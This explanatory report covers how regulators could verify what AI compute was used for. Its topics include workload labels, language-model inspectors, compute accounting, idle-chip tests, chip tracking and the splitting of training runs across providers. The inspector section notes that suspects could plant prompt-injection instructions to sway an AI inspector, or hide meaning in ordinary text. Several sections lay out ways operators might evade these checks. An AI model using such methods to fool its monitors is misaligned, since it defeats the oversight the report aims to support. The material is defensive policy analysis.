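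Certificates that tie each answer to a particular model would support this check, but they are not yet common. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to govern inference, found that only one vendor offered even part of what is needed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such service. It considers requiring these certificates feasible within two to three years, since companies could adapt existing protected hardware.

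### Safety and capability research

Companies have a strong incentive to label work as safety research if a rule limits other research. In the Institute for Progress proposal, safety work includes work that makes society more resilient. That definition is so broad that a company could satisfy the rule while changing very little of what it does.

The hardware reveals little about a workload's purpose. Reflection AI used reinforcement learning to train its model both to write software and to refuse dangerous requests. Its service for running isolated test environments handles training, evaluation and generating training data. But the company's scheduling software separated some of these jobs by priority and type. An auditor could compare such labels with the external declaration. A company would struggle to present a job as safety research if its engineers had entered it as training for the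 next product.

A job's code is better evidence of its purpose than its title. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the answers shows what the developer is trying to improve. A run that rewards correct software is capability research, and one that rewards refusing to help with a weapon is safety research. Budgets, research proposals and the later use of the results can confirm the purpose. If a run was labelled a small safety experiment but its weights went into the next flagship model, the auditor would have reason to recheck the label.

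Some work is both safety and capability research. Developers test whether a model still helps with acceptable requests as well as whether it refuses harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Reflection AI reports that its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Training that raises both figures makes the model safer and more useful. Evidence about the job cannot divide it between the two labels, so the rule has to specify how to classify it. One option is to count mixed work as capability research unless the company has agreed an exception with the auditor before the run starts. That would discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work, but it would also discourage some useful safety work.

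### General, biological and cyber models

For biological models, the natural thing to check is the training data. DNA and protein sequences have small alphabets and recognisable formats, so software can find most of them without understanding the research. Cloud providers can't do this from their own records. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can establish what type of workload a customer ran and how much computing it used, but need access to the customer's code and data to verify the training data or whether the customer ran a particular test. The check therefore has to happen in a closed environment or rely on certificates from the chips.

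The definition of the risk category also matters. The rescinded US order had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If such sequences made up 1 trillion of job A's 10 trillion tokens, they would be only 10% of the data, so the lower threshold would not apply, even though the model might have been trained on more biological data than a small specialised model. A limit on the absolute number of sequences would avoid this.

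Cyber models have no comparable data test, because models learn to repair software and learn how it fails from the same code. The evidence has to come from testing what the finished model can do. Reflection AI's report covers tests for biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, including a cyber evaluation by an outside company, Irregular. Such a test supports a declaration only if the tested weights have the same fingerprint as the deployed ones.

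Capability tests are better at refuting the label "general, low risk" than at confirming it. A high score shows that a model has an ability, however the developer labeled the model. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools, and the model may do better after a little more training.

### How automated inspectors work

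Some labels can only be checked by reading the model's inputs and outputs. Cankaya regards running an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and designs his system around it. He expects a system that can detect this could also detect unapproved models and hidden training.

A language model would inspect each sampled record inside the closed environment, after other software had confirmed that the record was genuine. The model would receive the record and a question, such as whether the text helps to plan a cyberattack, and return a short verdict. Human inspectors could not read enough records, because even sparse sampling could mean screening millions of workloads a day, and the operator would not want strangers to see its customers' messages.

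Cankaya describes three forerunners:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads a recording of a chip's power, memory use and other telemetry, and judges whether the job was training and how large the model was. It also gives its confidence and the signals it relied on.
- Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use Claude and gives staff only high-level summaries. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not connect its results to automatic penalties.
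- *Agentic Witnessing* has a language model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Its designers rely on protected hardware, which Cankaya would replace with his closed room.

Restricting the answers protects the operator by limiting how much they can reveal. An answer chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits, so 1,000 questions could reveal no more than 2,000 bits. But even a few bits can give away sensitive information, such as whether a company is working on a particular technique, so both sides would need to agree on the questions.

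Inspectors will also wrongly flag acceptable work. Suppose a verifier uses an inspector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable requests. If 10 of 100,000 requests break a rule, the inspector would flag 9 violations and about 1,000 acceptable requests. Someone would have to review every flagged request, and an operator could reasonably object to an accusation based on a single flag.

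The same inspector could be adequate for judging a whole job. Suppose it could recognise, with the same error rates, prompts that the operator had written to produce training data. It would flag about 455 of 1,000 requests from the version of job B where half served no customer, but only about 10 of 1,000 from an honest job. With a difference this large, individual mistakes hardly matter. Automated inspectors are therefore more promising for detecting large-scale mislabelling than rare misuse, though nobody has shown that an inspector could recognise such prompts when an operator tries to disguise them as customers' requests.

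Deliberate deception is harder to allow for than random error. The suspect may have written the text that the inspector reads, and may have included instructions meant to change the inspector's verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* names this attack, known as prompt injection, as a risk. Models trained to deceive might also hide meaning in ordinary-looking text. A harmful project can consist of requests that are each harmless on their own, so an inspector that sees one request at a time will miss it. Reading all of an account's requests together would help, but would also expose more about the customer.

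Cankaya's main answer is to keep the evidence and screen it again later, because an operator that fools today's inspector can't know which patterns next year's will recognise. This is a good deterrent for a party that fears discovery at any time, but it is less useful when the harm comes quickly. It also reduces customers' privacy, because the operator must store their messages for longer.

### Asking the people involved

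Staff usually know what a job was for. Using half of job B as training data requires people to write the prompts, filter the answers and pass them to the team training the new model. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. These three methods need little or no new technology, so governments could introduce them before most of the hardware is ready.

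Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large false label would be hard to keep secret at a company with hundreds of engineers who change jobs often, and easier in a state project with a small, carefully chosen staff. Engineers who each see only part of the work may not realise that a label is false.

An inspector can interview several people separately about the same job and compare their accounts with the code and the budget. This works only if some of them lie badly or don't know what they are supposed to say. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, but third parties have difficulty checking it.

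Testimony should carry more weight in checking a workload's purpose than in checking its number of operations, which instruments can measure better. A verifier can also use testimony to choose which of thousands of jobs to examine, and then use the records to confirm or refute the testimony.

### Risk category as a self-classification

An operator assigns the risk category by applying a rule to its own work. Some rules are simple arithmetic, such as the EU's compute threshold, and a verifier who has confirmed the amount of compute can repeat the comparison. Other categories depend on judgements about use and harm, and the operator usually saves money if it judges its own work to be low risk.

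The EU's AI Act contains both kinds. Its rules for high-risk systems concern applications, such as tools for hiring, education or law enforcement, whatever computation went into the underlying model. In the version adopted in 2024, a provider whose system falls into one of the listed areas can still conclude that it isn't high-risk, if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exception covers systems that:

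- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment or influencing it without proper human review
- prepare for an assessment that falls into one of the listed areas

A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system and give the documents to the national authorities if they ask. No authority has to approve the assessment first.

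Suppose a company uses job B's model in a tool for employers. The company could argue that the tool performs a narrow procedural task if it files each application under the right vacancy, but not if it scores the applicants. The chips do the same kind of inference in both cases. A sample of the tool's requests would show which task it performs, but the explanation would come from the company that built the tool, and the data-centre operator may know nothing about it. The verifier needs the tool's instructions, its output and an account of how employers use it.

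This is self-reporting backed by documents that the provider writes. The strongest pressure for accuracy comes afterwards, when an authority can examine the system itself and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. That deters a company that sells its product openly more than one whose tool only a few clients see.

Providers of general-purpose models can contest the presumption of systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). They must submit their arguments with the notification and show that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new, detailed and objective reasons.

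A provider's challenge to the presumption is easier to verify than a claim to the exception for high-risk systems, because it concerns one model that the Commission can test. A provider might show that a model trained with 1.04×10^25 FLOP performs no better than models below the threshold. The Commission would want to choose at least some of the tests and confirm the weights' fingerprint. Even if the result is correct, Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to establish, by separate analysis, whether passing a given test or staying below a given number of operations addresses the danger that the rule was written for.

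## Finding work left out of the declaration

A verifier can confirm every declared job and still miss one that the operator left out. To catch such omissions, the verifier compares the declared jobs with the site's capacity, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Capacity is measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The verifier takes the site's total chip-hours and subtracts those the verified jobs needed and those the operator can show were idle. The verifier has to assume that forbidden work could have filled the rest.

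### The sum for June

The hypothetical site has 10,000 chips and June has 720 hours, so its capacity for the month is 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the verifier has confirmed job A by re-execution but knows nothing reliable about job B. Job A occupied every chip for 416.7 hours, so it accounts for about 4.17 million chip-hours and leaves about 3.03 million unexplained.

At 40% utilisation, 3.03 million chip-hours are enough for 4.4×10^24 FLOP of training. The operator could have trained a second model of 100 billion parameters on about 7 trillion tokens, or continued training job A's model. Continued training at 37% utilisation would have been enough to take that model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

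The remainder is larger if job A could have run faster, for instance because the operator declared deliberately slow code. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest crediting each job only with the chip-hours an efficient version would have needed. They note that training runs already commonly reach about 50% utilisation.

| Utilisation assumed for job A and hidden work | Chip-hours job A explains | Unexplained chip-hours | Training that the remainder could hold |
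|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.17 million | 3.03 million | 4.4×10^24 FLOP |
| 50% | 3.33 million | 3.87 million | 7.0×10^24 FLOP |
| 60% | 2.78 million | 4.42 million | 9.6×10^24 FLOP |

Even at 60% utilisation, the remainder is slightly too small to train a separate model above the EU threshold. Ruling out smaller runs takes far more precision. At the same utilisation, a hidden run of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, needs only about 46,000 chip-hours, so the verifier would have to account for 99.4% of June's chip-hours. Ordinary variation in throughput can exceed the remaining 0.6%. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day during Llama 3's training. At the invented site, 1–2% of the month is 72,000 to 144,000 chip-hours.

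Crediting only efficient work also penalises honest operators. If job B really was inference, but requests arrived unevenly and the chips averaged 10% utilisation, a verifier who assumed 40% would credit the job with about 760,000 of its 3.03 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the utilisation engineers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and helping operators who fall short, perhaps with compensation. Between rival states, that help would mean transferring technology.

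Their other two methods rely more on sensors. In one, the verifier estimates the total number of operations from power readings and compares it with the verified jobs, allowing for an agreed amount of recomputation. Forbidding recomputation would make training considerably less efficient but would not affect the efficiency of inference. In the other, the verifier counts only the chip-hours whose power or data traffic shows the pattern expected of a verified job. An operator might defeat this by running a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether that is possible.

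An operator can also hide work at a site with several types of chip. Suppose one server can do 100 units of training or 200 of inference in a day, and a second can do 200 of training or 100 of inference. If the operator gives each server the work it does best, it gets 200 units of each. It could then declare only 100 of each, claim it had assigned the servers the other way round, and hide the other 100 of each. A verifier can counter this by assuming a sensible assignment when it calculates how much capacity the declared work used.

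Scientific computing also leaves a gap, because re-executing AI jobs can't account for work such as a climate simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to ordinary processors, developing a comparable re-execution check for it, or letting inspectors read the code if it isn't sensitive.

A verifier who can't shrink the remainder can still make it less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text for customers but not the weight changes that chips exchange in training. During the last 12.6 days of June, one such group could perform about 5.6×10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The site would have 78 groups, but the operator could not easily combine them into one run. But methods for training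 over slow connections are improving, so the limit would need regular review.

### Slow jobs and surplus power

Compute accounting also catches an operator that hides work by overstating how long a declared job ran. If the operator declares that job A took the whole of June at 23% utilisation, a verifier who expects 40% still calculates that the job needed only 4.17 million chip-hours. The same 3.03 million chip-hours remain unexplained, even though the declaration assigns every hour to a job.

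Sensors can support a suspicion of undeclared work. A program that spends much of its time waiting should draw less power than an efficient one, so readings near full load for 30 days would be hard to reconcile with 23% utilisation. Surplus power is easier to spot if the operator claims the site stood idle after job A. At 1 kilowatt per chip, including servers and cooling, the site draws about 10 megawatts when the chips are working. If the meter still showed 10 megawatts on 25 June, the chips were not idle.

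Power is much weaker evidence for small discrepancies, because an operator can save energy on the declared work and spend it on hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues treat only a high reading as suspicious, since hidden work can only increase energy use.

Where the verifier places the meters affects both cost and precision. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling and ordinary processors, whose share the verifier then has to estimate. Measuring each chip avoids that estimate but may require inserting thousands of devices into the servers. A probe on each chip, like Kimpson's, could also help identify what the chip was running. To count active chip-hours, Baker and colleagues favour meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators,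 and compare the readings with the heat the site gives off.

### Showing that a chip was idle

Suppose the operator declares that 2,000 chips stood idle from 18 June while the others served customers. The idle chips could have supplied about 607,000 chip-hours, enough for 8.7×10^23 FLOP of training. The simplest way to prove they were idle is to switch the servers off and let the verifier seal them or read the power meter. An operator that wants to keep them ready for a surge in demand needs another way to prove it.

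One option is a memory challenge, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments and times the answers. Random data can't be compressed, so the operator would have to delete some of it to make room for a model. If the verifier then asks for a deleted piece, the machine has to fetch it from somewhere else, and the answer arrives late.

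According to Cankaya, reading a machine's own main memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, and a small read from one of the fastest solid-state drives takes about 3 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the network card's own timing varies by up to a few hundred nanoseconds, so the difference between local memory and another server's should be measurable. But he knows of no demonstration in which a probe on the network told the two apart. The verifier might have to disconnect the servers from each other or install a probe in each one.

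Filling the memory also wipes it, including the weights of any hidden training run in progress. To resume the run, the operator would have to bring in a saved copy from elsewhere, possibly past a network tap. Cankaya estimates that wiping the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives takes hours. If the invented site spent half an hour wiping all its memory at once, it would lose 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.07% of the month's total. Doing so every day would use up about 2%. Wiping chips that are supposed to be idle would lose almost no computing time, and the random data could stay in memory until the operator needed the chips again.

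Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to infer whether a GPU was busy without trusting either the GPU or the computer that controls it. They set four kinds of timed task:

- a puzzle in which the GPU tries one input after another until a scrambling function gives a result below a target
- long chains of squarings, where each step needs the previous result, so that extra processors can't shorten a chain
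- puzzles built on multiplying matrices of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers, which occupy the circuits that AI models use most
- questions about 60 gigabytes of random data that should be in the GPU's memory

They ran the first two on an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, and the other two on an H100. The first three tasks took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Luck affects how quickly a GPU solves the puzzles, so a verifier needs many answers before drawing a conclusion. The chains of squarings gave steadier times.

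The memory test gave the clearest result. Across 550 measurements, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the random data were in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay. A small model could still fit beside the data, since the test filled only 60 of a standard H100's 80 gigabytes.

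In ten-minute trials with a language model running, the three computing tasks raised power use, and the continuous ones noticeably slowed the model. The memory test ran at random moments over two minutes and had a negligible effect on speed and power, but the 60 gigabytes were unavailable for other work.

Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or wrongly flag an honest operator. The competing programs were language models answering prompts, so the results don't show how training would affect the times. An operator could also pause a hidden job whenever a task arrived and resume it afterwards. Continuous tasks would prevent this, but they would keep the 2,000 idle chips working and consume up to about 0.6 gigawatt-hours over the 12.6 days.

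A more serious weakness is that another GPU of the same model could do the task. Monfared and colleagues accept this in their design, but in compute accounting it would let an operator run the task on an unlisted H100 while the listed one kept training.

| Test | Shown on real hardware | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Timed computing tasks (Monfared and colleagues) | yes, on a T4 and an H100 | more power, slower work |
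| 60-gigabyte memory test (Monfared and colleagues) | yes, on an H100 | most of the GPU's memory, little time |
| Full memory wipe (Cankaya) | first experiments only | tens of minutes; hours with drives |
| Telling servers apart by response time (Cankaya) | no | unknown |
| Current probe (Kimpson) | yes, on one H200 | no downtime during monitoring |
| Compute accounting for a whole site (Baker and colleagues) | no | meters and inspections |

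Cankaya hopes to combine such evidence with re-execution. Repeating a job exactly can show how much memory and arithmetic it needed, and a simulation of the site could then compare those needs with what the hardware had available. He says others are working on this but have not yet published.

### Chips missing from the inventory

The June calculations assume that the site has 10,000 chips. If it has another 1,000 that the operator never listed, they add 720,000 chip-hours, enough for about 10^24 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation. Checking that every listed chip is present would not reveal them, so inspectors also have to search the racks for unlisted chips, and the verifier needs a way to find chips in other buildings.

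*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Such a search could miss a training run split across several sites, since each may be too small to attract attention. Chips also pass through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. The verifier would first establish where existing chips are, through declarations and inspections, and record new ones as they leave the factory. Cameras, inspections or devices on the chips would then show whether they stayed where they should.

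A registry built this way would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and record every sale or move. It also has to record when a chip is permanently taken out of use. Suppose the operator reports 100 chips as broken but keeps using them in another building. In a year, those chips could perform about 1.3×10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The verifier therefore needs to see chips reported as broken, or watch someone destroy them, before removing them from the registry.

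The chips already missing are a larger problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, 45 times as many as the invented site has. A registry that starts with new chips would leave out the smuggled ones unless inspectors found them or their owners came forward.

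Satellite images can show a large new building with cooling equipment, and grid records can show unexplained electricity demand, but neither shows which chips are inside. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would draw about 10 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial sites do, and a site with its own generators might not appear in grid records. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust supplements to verification. They expect more from human sources, because staff at suppliers may know about an undeclared data centre even if nobody at the AI company talks.

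### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. The chip signs each answer with its private key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the answer comes from no more than about 500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can make the chip seem farther away but not closer. The check reveals only a rough location, which protects the owner's privacy to some extent. However, if someone extracts the private key, another device can answer in the chip's place, so the check works against a state only if the chip can withstand the state's attempts to tamper with it.

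In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq, the Senate then included a companion version in its annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

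The committee's version gives the Department of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signals from the chip, or accept on-site audits or inventories. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which would give an operator time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is practical, and the department could address it by requiring visits at short notice.

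The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

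The act is meant to stop smuggling, and it covers only chips that leave the US or move within or between foreign countries. It would not require an American operator with a domestic site like the invented one to prove how many chips it had. The operator's foreign competitors might have to account for every chip, but they would not have to account for the work those chips did.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a customer can rent it from another country. Congress has treated remote use as a separate problem. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package, includes provisions to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing them would require operators to know their customers, and the Mondaq advisory already recommends that data centres track who owns and uses the GPUs they host, and for what purpose.

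## Finding jobs split across runs, accounts and providers

A declaration can list every job correctly and still hide that several of them are parts of one larger job. This is called structuring, a term from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split a large sum and deposit it over several days or through several accounts. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to many more reports and to more evasion by customers. Congress later made structuring itself a crime.

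### One run at three providers

Suppose a developer without its own data centre wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2×10^25 FLOP. It could rent the whole invented site for about 35 days, and the bill would show a job above the EU threshold. If it instead splits the training equally among three cloud providers with sites of that size, each records a job of 4×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The developer, as the customer, makes a declaration for each job, and all three can be accurate about the chips, hours, operations and kind of work.

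The developer can divide the run in several ways:

- In time: it trains for 11.6 days at one provider, copies the weights to the next and continues there. An operator can do the same at a single site by declaring successive jobs as separate projects.
- Across accounts: companies that the developer secretly controls place the orders, perhaps all with the same provider.
- In parallel: each provider trains a copy of the model on a third of the data, using a third of its chips for 35 days. The copies regularly exchange what they have learned.
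- Across small clusters: the developer buys its own chips, spreads them over many sites too small to register and connects them over the internet.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes splitting a training job over time as the simplest and cheapest method, because the training itself hardly changes.

Training at several sites is not a sign of cheating unless the developer hides that the jobs belong together. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place.

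The actual cases of structuring in these papers come from banks. The AI cases are hypothetical, and Kryś and colleagues say they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt one. Egan and Heim describe a real gap in cloud oversight. In 2023, Chinese organisations could rent US chips that they were not allowed to buy, because the export rules did not cover remote use. Those customers therefore had no need to split their orders.

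### Whether splitting lowers the total

Splitting a training run does not reduce the total that counts under the EU's rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the threshold to the cumulative computation used to train a model, regardless of where the training took place or how many jobs it took, and the guidelines' rule on starting weights covers a model that passes from one provider to the next. The developer in the example therefore has to notify the Commission of a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 likewise counts the compute for later fine-tuning and other material changes together with that of the original run. Both laws put the duty on the developer, who, unlike any of the three cloud providers, knows the total.

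Under rules about clusters, by contrast, a developer can fall below the threshold by splitting its hardware. The rescinded US executive order required companies to report clusters above a certain speed, and a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025 would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. A developer that built two clusters of 15 H100s instead of one of 30 would not have to register either under the treaty. A regulator can prevent this only by changing the definition of a cluster or by detecting the model that the clusters produce.

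### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require cloud providers to check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. Before a customer passed a set number of operations, the provider would collect its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would also ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. It would compare the answers with government registers and watch for later changes, such as an order much larger than the stated project needs.

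A provider can track a customer's operations from billing data alone. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, each provider in the example would record 40%, so no warning would appear. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, since frontier models cost so much more than other work. That is probably true of honest customers, but a customer that splits its run can choose how far below the threshold each part falls.

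Egan and Heim rely on the provider's own fraud prevention to find one customer behind several accounts. Shell companies make this harder because they hide who is in charge. Egan and Heim hoped a US rule due to start in January 2024 would help by making companies name the people who control them, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Still, few companies rent chips on this scale, so investigators could examine them individually. A new company with no product and no clear source of money would attract attention if it rented 3,333 chips for five weeks.

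Even when a provider has linked the accounts, their combined use is only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as its final training, because developers experiment first. At the high end of that range, a customer that has used 1.2×10^25 FLOP may have trained nothing larger than 3×10^24 FLOP. The total is a reason for the verifier to ask about the customer's jobs, but it doesn't establish that they were one job.

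### How many providers a large run needs

Heim and colleagues treat cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers for the regulator. They want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount of computation. If a customer splits a model's training between two providers, the total at each may stay below the threshold. But each provider can still notice a customer that computes fast enough to pass the threshold within a normal training period.

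They consider splits within one provider fairly easy to find, since the provider sees all its data centres. Splits across providers are harder to find, but they argue that a well-placed threshold would make such splits impractical. Each generation of models has needed about ten times as much training computation as the one before. If the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep every part below it. It would be difficult to find that many providers with enough chips, and even harder to do so unnoticed.

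This argument depends on where the threshold is. The run in the example is only 20% above the EU line, so splitting it between two providers would be enough to keep each part below the line. GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.6×10^25 FLOP, would need seven providers. Smaller parts are also easier to place. By Heim and colleagues' own figures, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. A tenth of that run would take 6,000 chips, which is fewer than the invented site has, and more companies can supply 6,000 chips than 60,000. A developer could also split a run across several accounts at one provider, if the provider's customer checks failed to connect them.

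The argument is weaker still for a developer with its own data centre. It could do most of the training there and the rest in the cloud, and only the cloud provider would be independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues note that a developer and a provider with close financial ties might collude, and suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes for such cases.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

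Seferis and Fist turn the idea into a procedure and argue that detecting structuring is probably feasible. Their conclusion rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record the size, length and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator.
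- The developer wants its model within about 18 months, so forcing it to take three years or more counts as success.

The procedure begins by sorting jobs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the program compares total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers with three limits. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. The program ignores the rest. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, because the parts of a split run may be small. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

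The program then examines every period in which the customer was active. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran side by side if they exchanged enough data. If the combined total or rate is too high, an inspector looks at the customer. In the three-provider example, the program would add 4×10^24 three times and flag the total.

Much of the program's ability to catch split runs comes from its limit on the rate. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that training a frontier model under it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is about 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 260 of the invented site's chips at 40% utilisation. Each third of the example uses 3,333 chips, so the program would flag each one separately, even if nobody knew about the other two. But it would also flag any other company that kept more than 260 such chips busy with training,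 and an honest inference service like the declared job B. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer violations. That seems reasonable at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, where the limit would be about 2,600 chips, but at the EU's threshold of 10^25 it could mean inspecting a good part of the industry.

A larger difficulty is that the procedure starts from a list of one customer's jobs. If three shell companies place the orders and nobody has discovered their common owner, the program receives three lists with one job each. It can still flag high rates, but it can't add the three jobs together. By assuming that identity has been verified, the procedure assumes away much of the problem it is meant to solve.

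Seferis and Fist also argue that a customer can only add to the signs of training, since fake activity never reduces the computation and communication that the run needs. This holds for the total number of operations but not for communication, which newer training methods reduce drastically. The paper discusses those methods as a future risk. It supports the procedure by reasoning through scenarios, without a trial on real cloud records, so it is not yet known how often the procedure would raise a false alarm.

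### Training over slow connections

In ordinary parallel training, the copies of a model exchange updates after every step. An update is about as large as the model, which is 200 gigabytes in the example. If each step processed 20 million tokens, the run would have a million steps of three seconds each. Every site would have to send 200 gigabytes every three seconds, or 200 petabytes over the run. Cloud providers could hardly overlook that much traffic, and ordinary internet connections could not carry it.

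DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of this traffic. Each site starts from the same weights, trains by itself for many steps, then sends out the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The program averages these differences, applies the average to the shared weights and sends the result to the sites for the next round. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce the exchange by a factor of about 500. In the example, each site would then send 200 gigabytes every 25 minutes, or 400 terabytes in all.

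Seferis and Fist think such a reduction would still leave enough to detect, because the exchanges come at regular intervals and a normal training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world. Kryś and colleagues are less confident. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could spread each exchange over several training steps so that no regular pattern remained. They think monitoring the amount of data and the addresses it goes to might reveal a split run, but only if providers share what they see. They also judge that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow to keep up.

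Compression reduces the traffic further. If the sites exchanged updates every 19 steps and compressed them 150-fold, each would send about 70 terabytes over the run, or 2 terabytes a day. The operator's declaration implies about 7 terabytes of text traffic a day for job B, so a provider that looked only at volume would find the hidden training less conspicuous than an ordinary service for customers. Exchanging even 2 terabytes a day with the outside is still odd for a job that looks like training, so volume becomes useful once the provider also knows what kind of work the chips are doing.

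Seferis and Fist concede that their procedure fails if the parts need almost no communication. This could happen with a mixture-of-experts model if the developer trained each expert separately and combined them at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but nobody has shown that it works for frontier models.

The evidence on how far these methods scale has changed quickly. Seferis and Fist cite experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, has since been trained over the internet using 4.8×10^23 FLOP, which is still only a twenty-fifth of the compute used in the example run.

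Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, where volunteers or small firms contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Decentralised training start-ups had raised about $145 million by 2025, and their models performed worse than others of similar size. A regulator can ask the organisation running a distributed job to declare the total computing power used, but a decentralised project may have nobody who is obliged to add it up.

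### Hundreds of small clusters

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) simulates a developer that avoids cloud providers. The developer buys its own chips and keeps each cluster at or below the computing power of 16 H100s, so it would not have to register any of them even under Scher and colleagues' treaty. The clusters communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. The developer has up to 740 days.

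| Target | Clusters | Chips | Parameters | Hardware cost | Efficient training that gives an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, limit in the proposed treaty | 2 | 32 H100s | 91 billion | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 FLOP |
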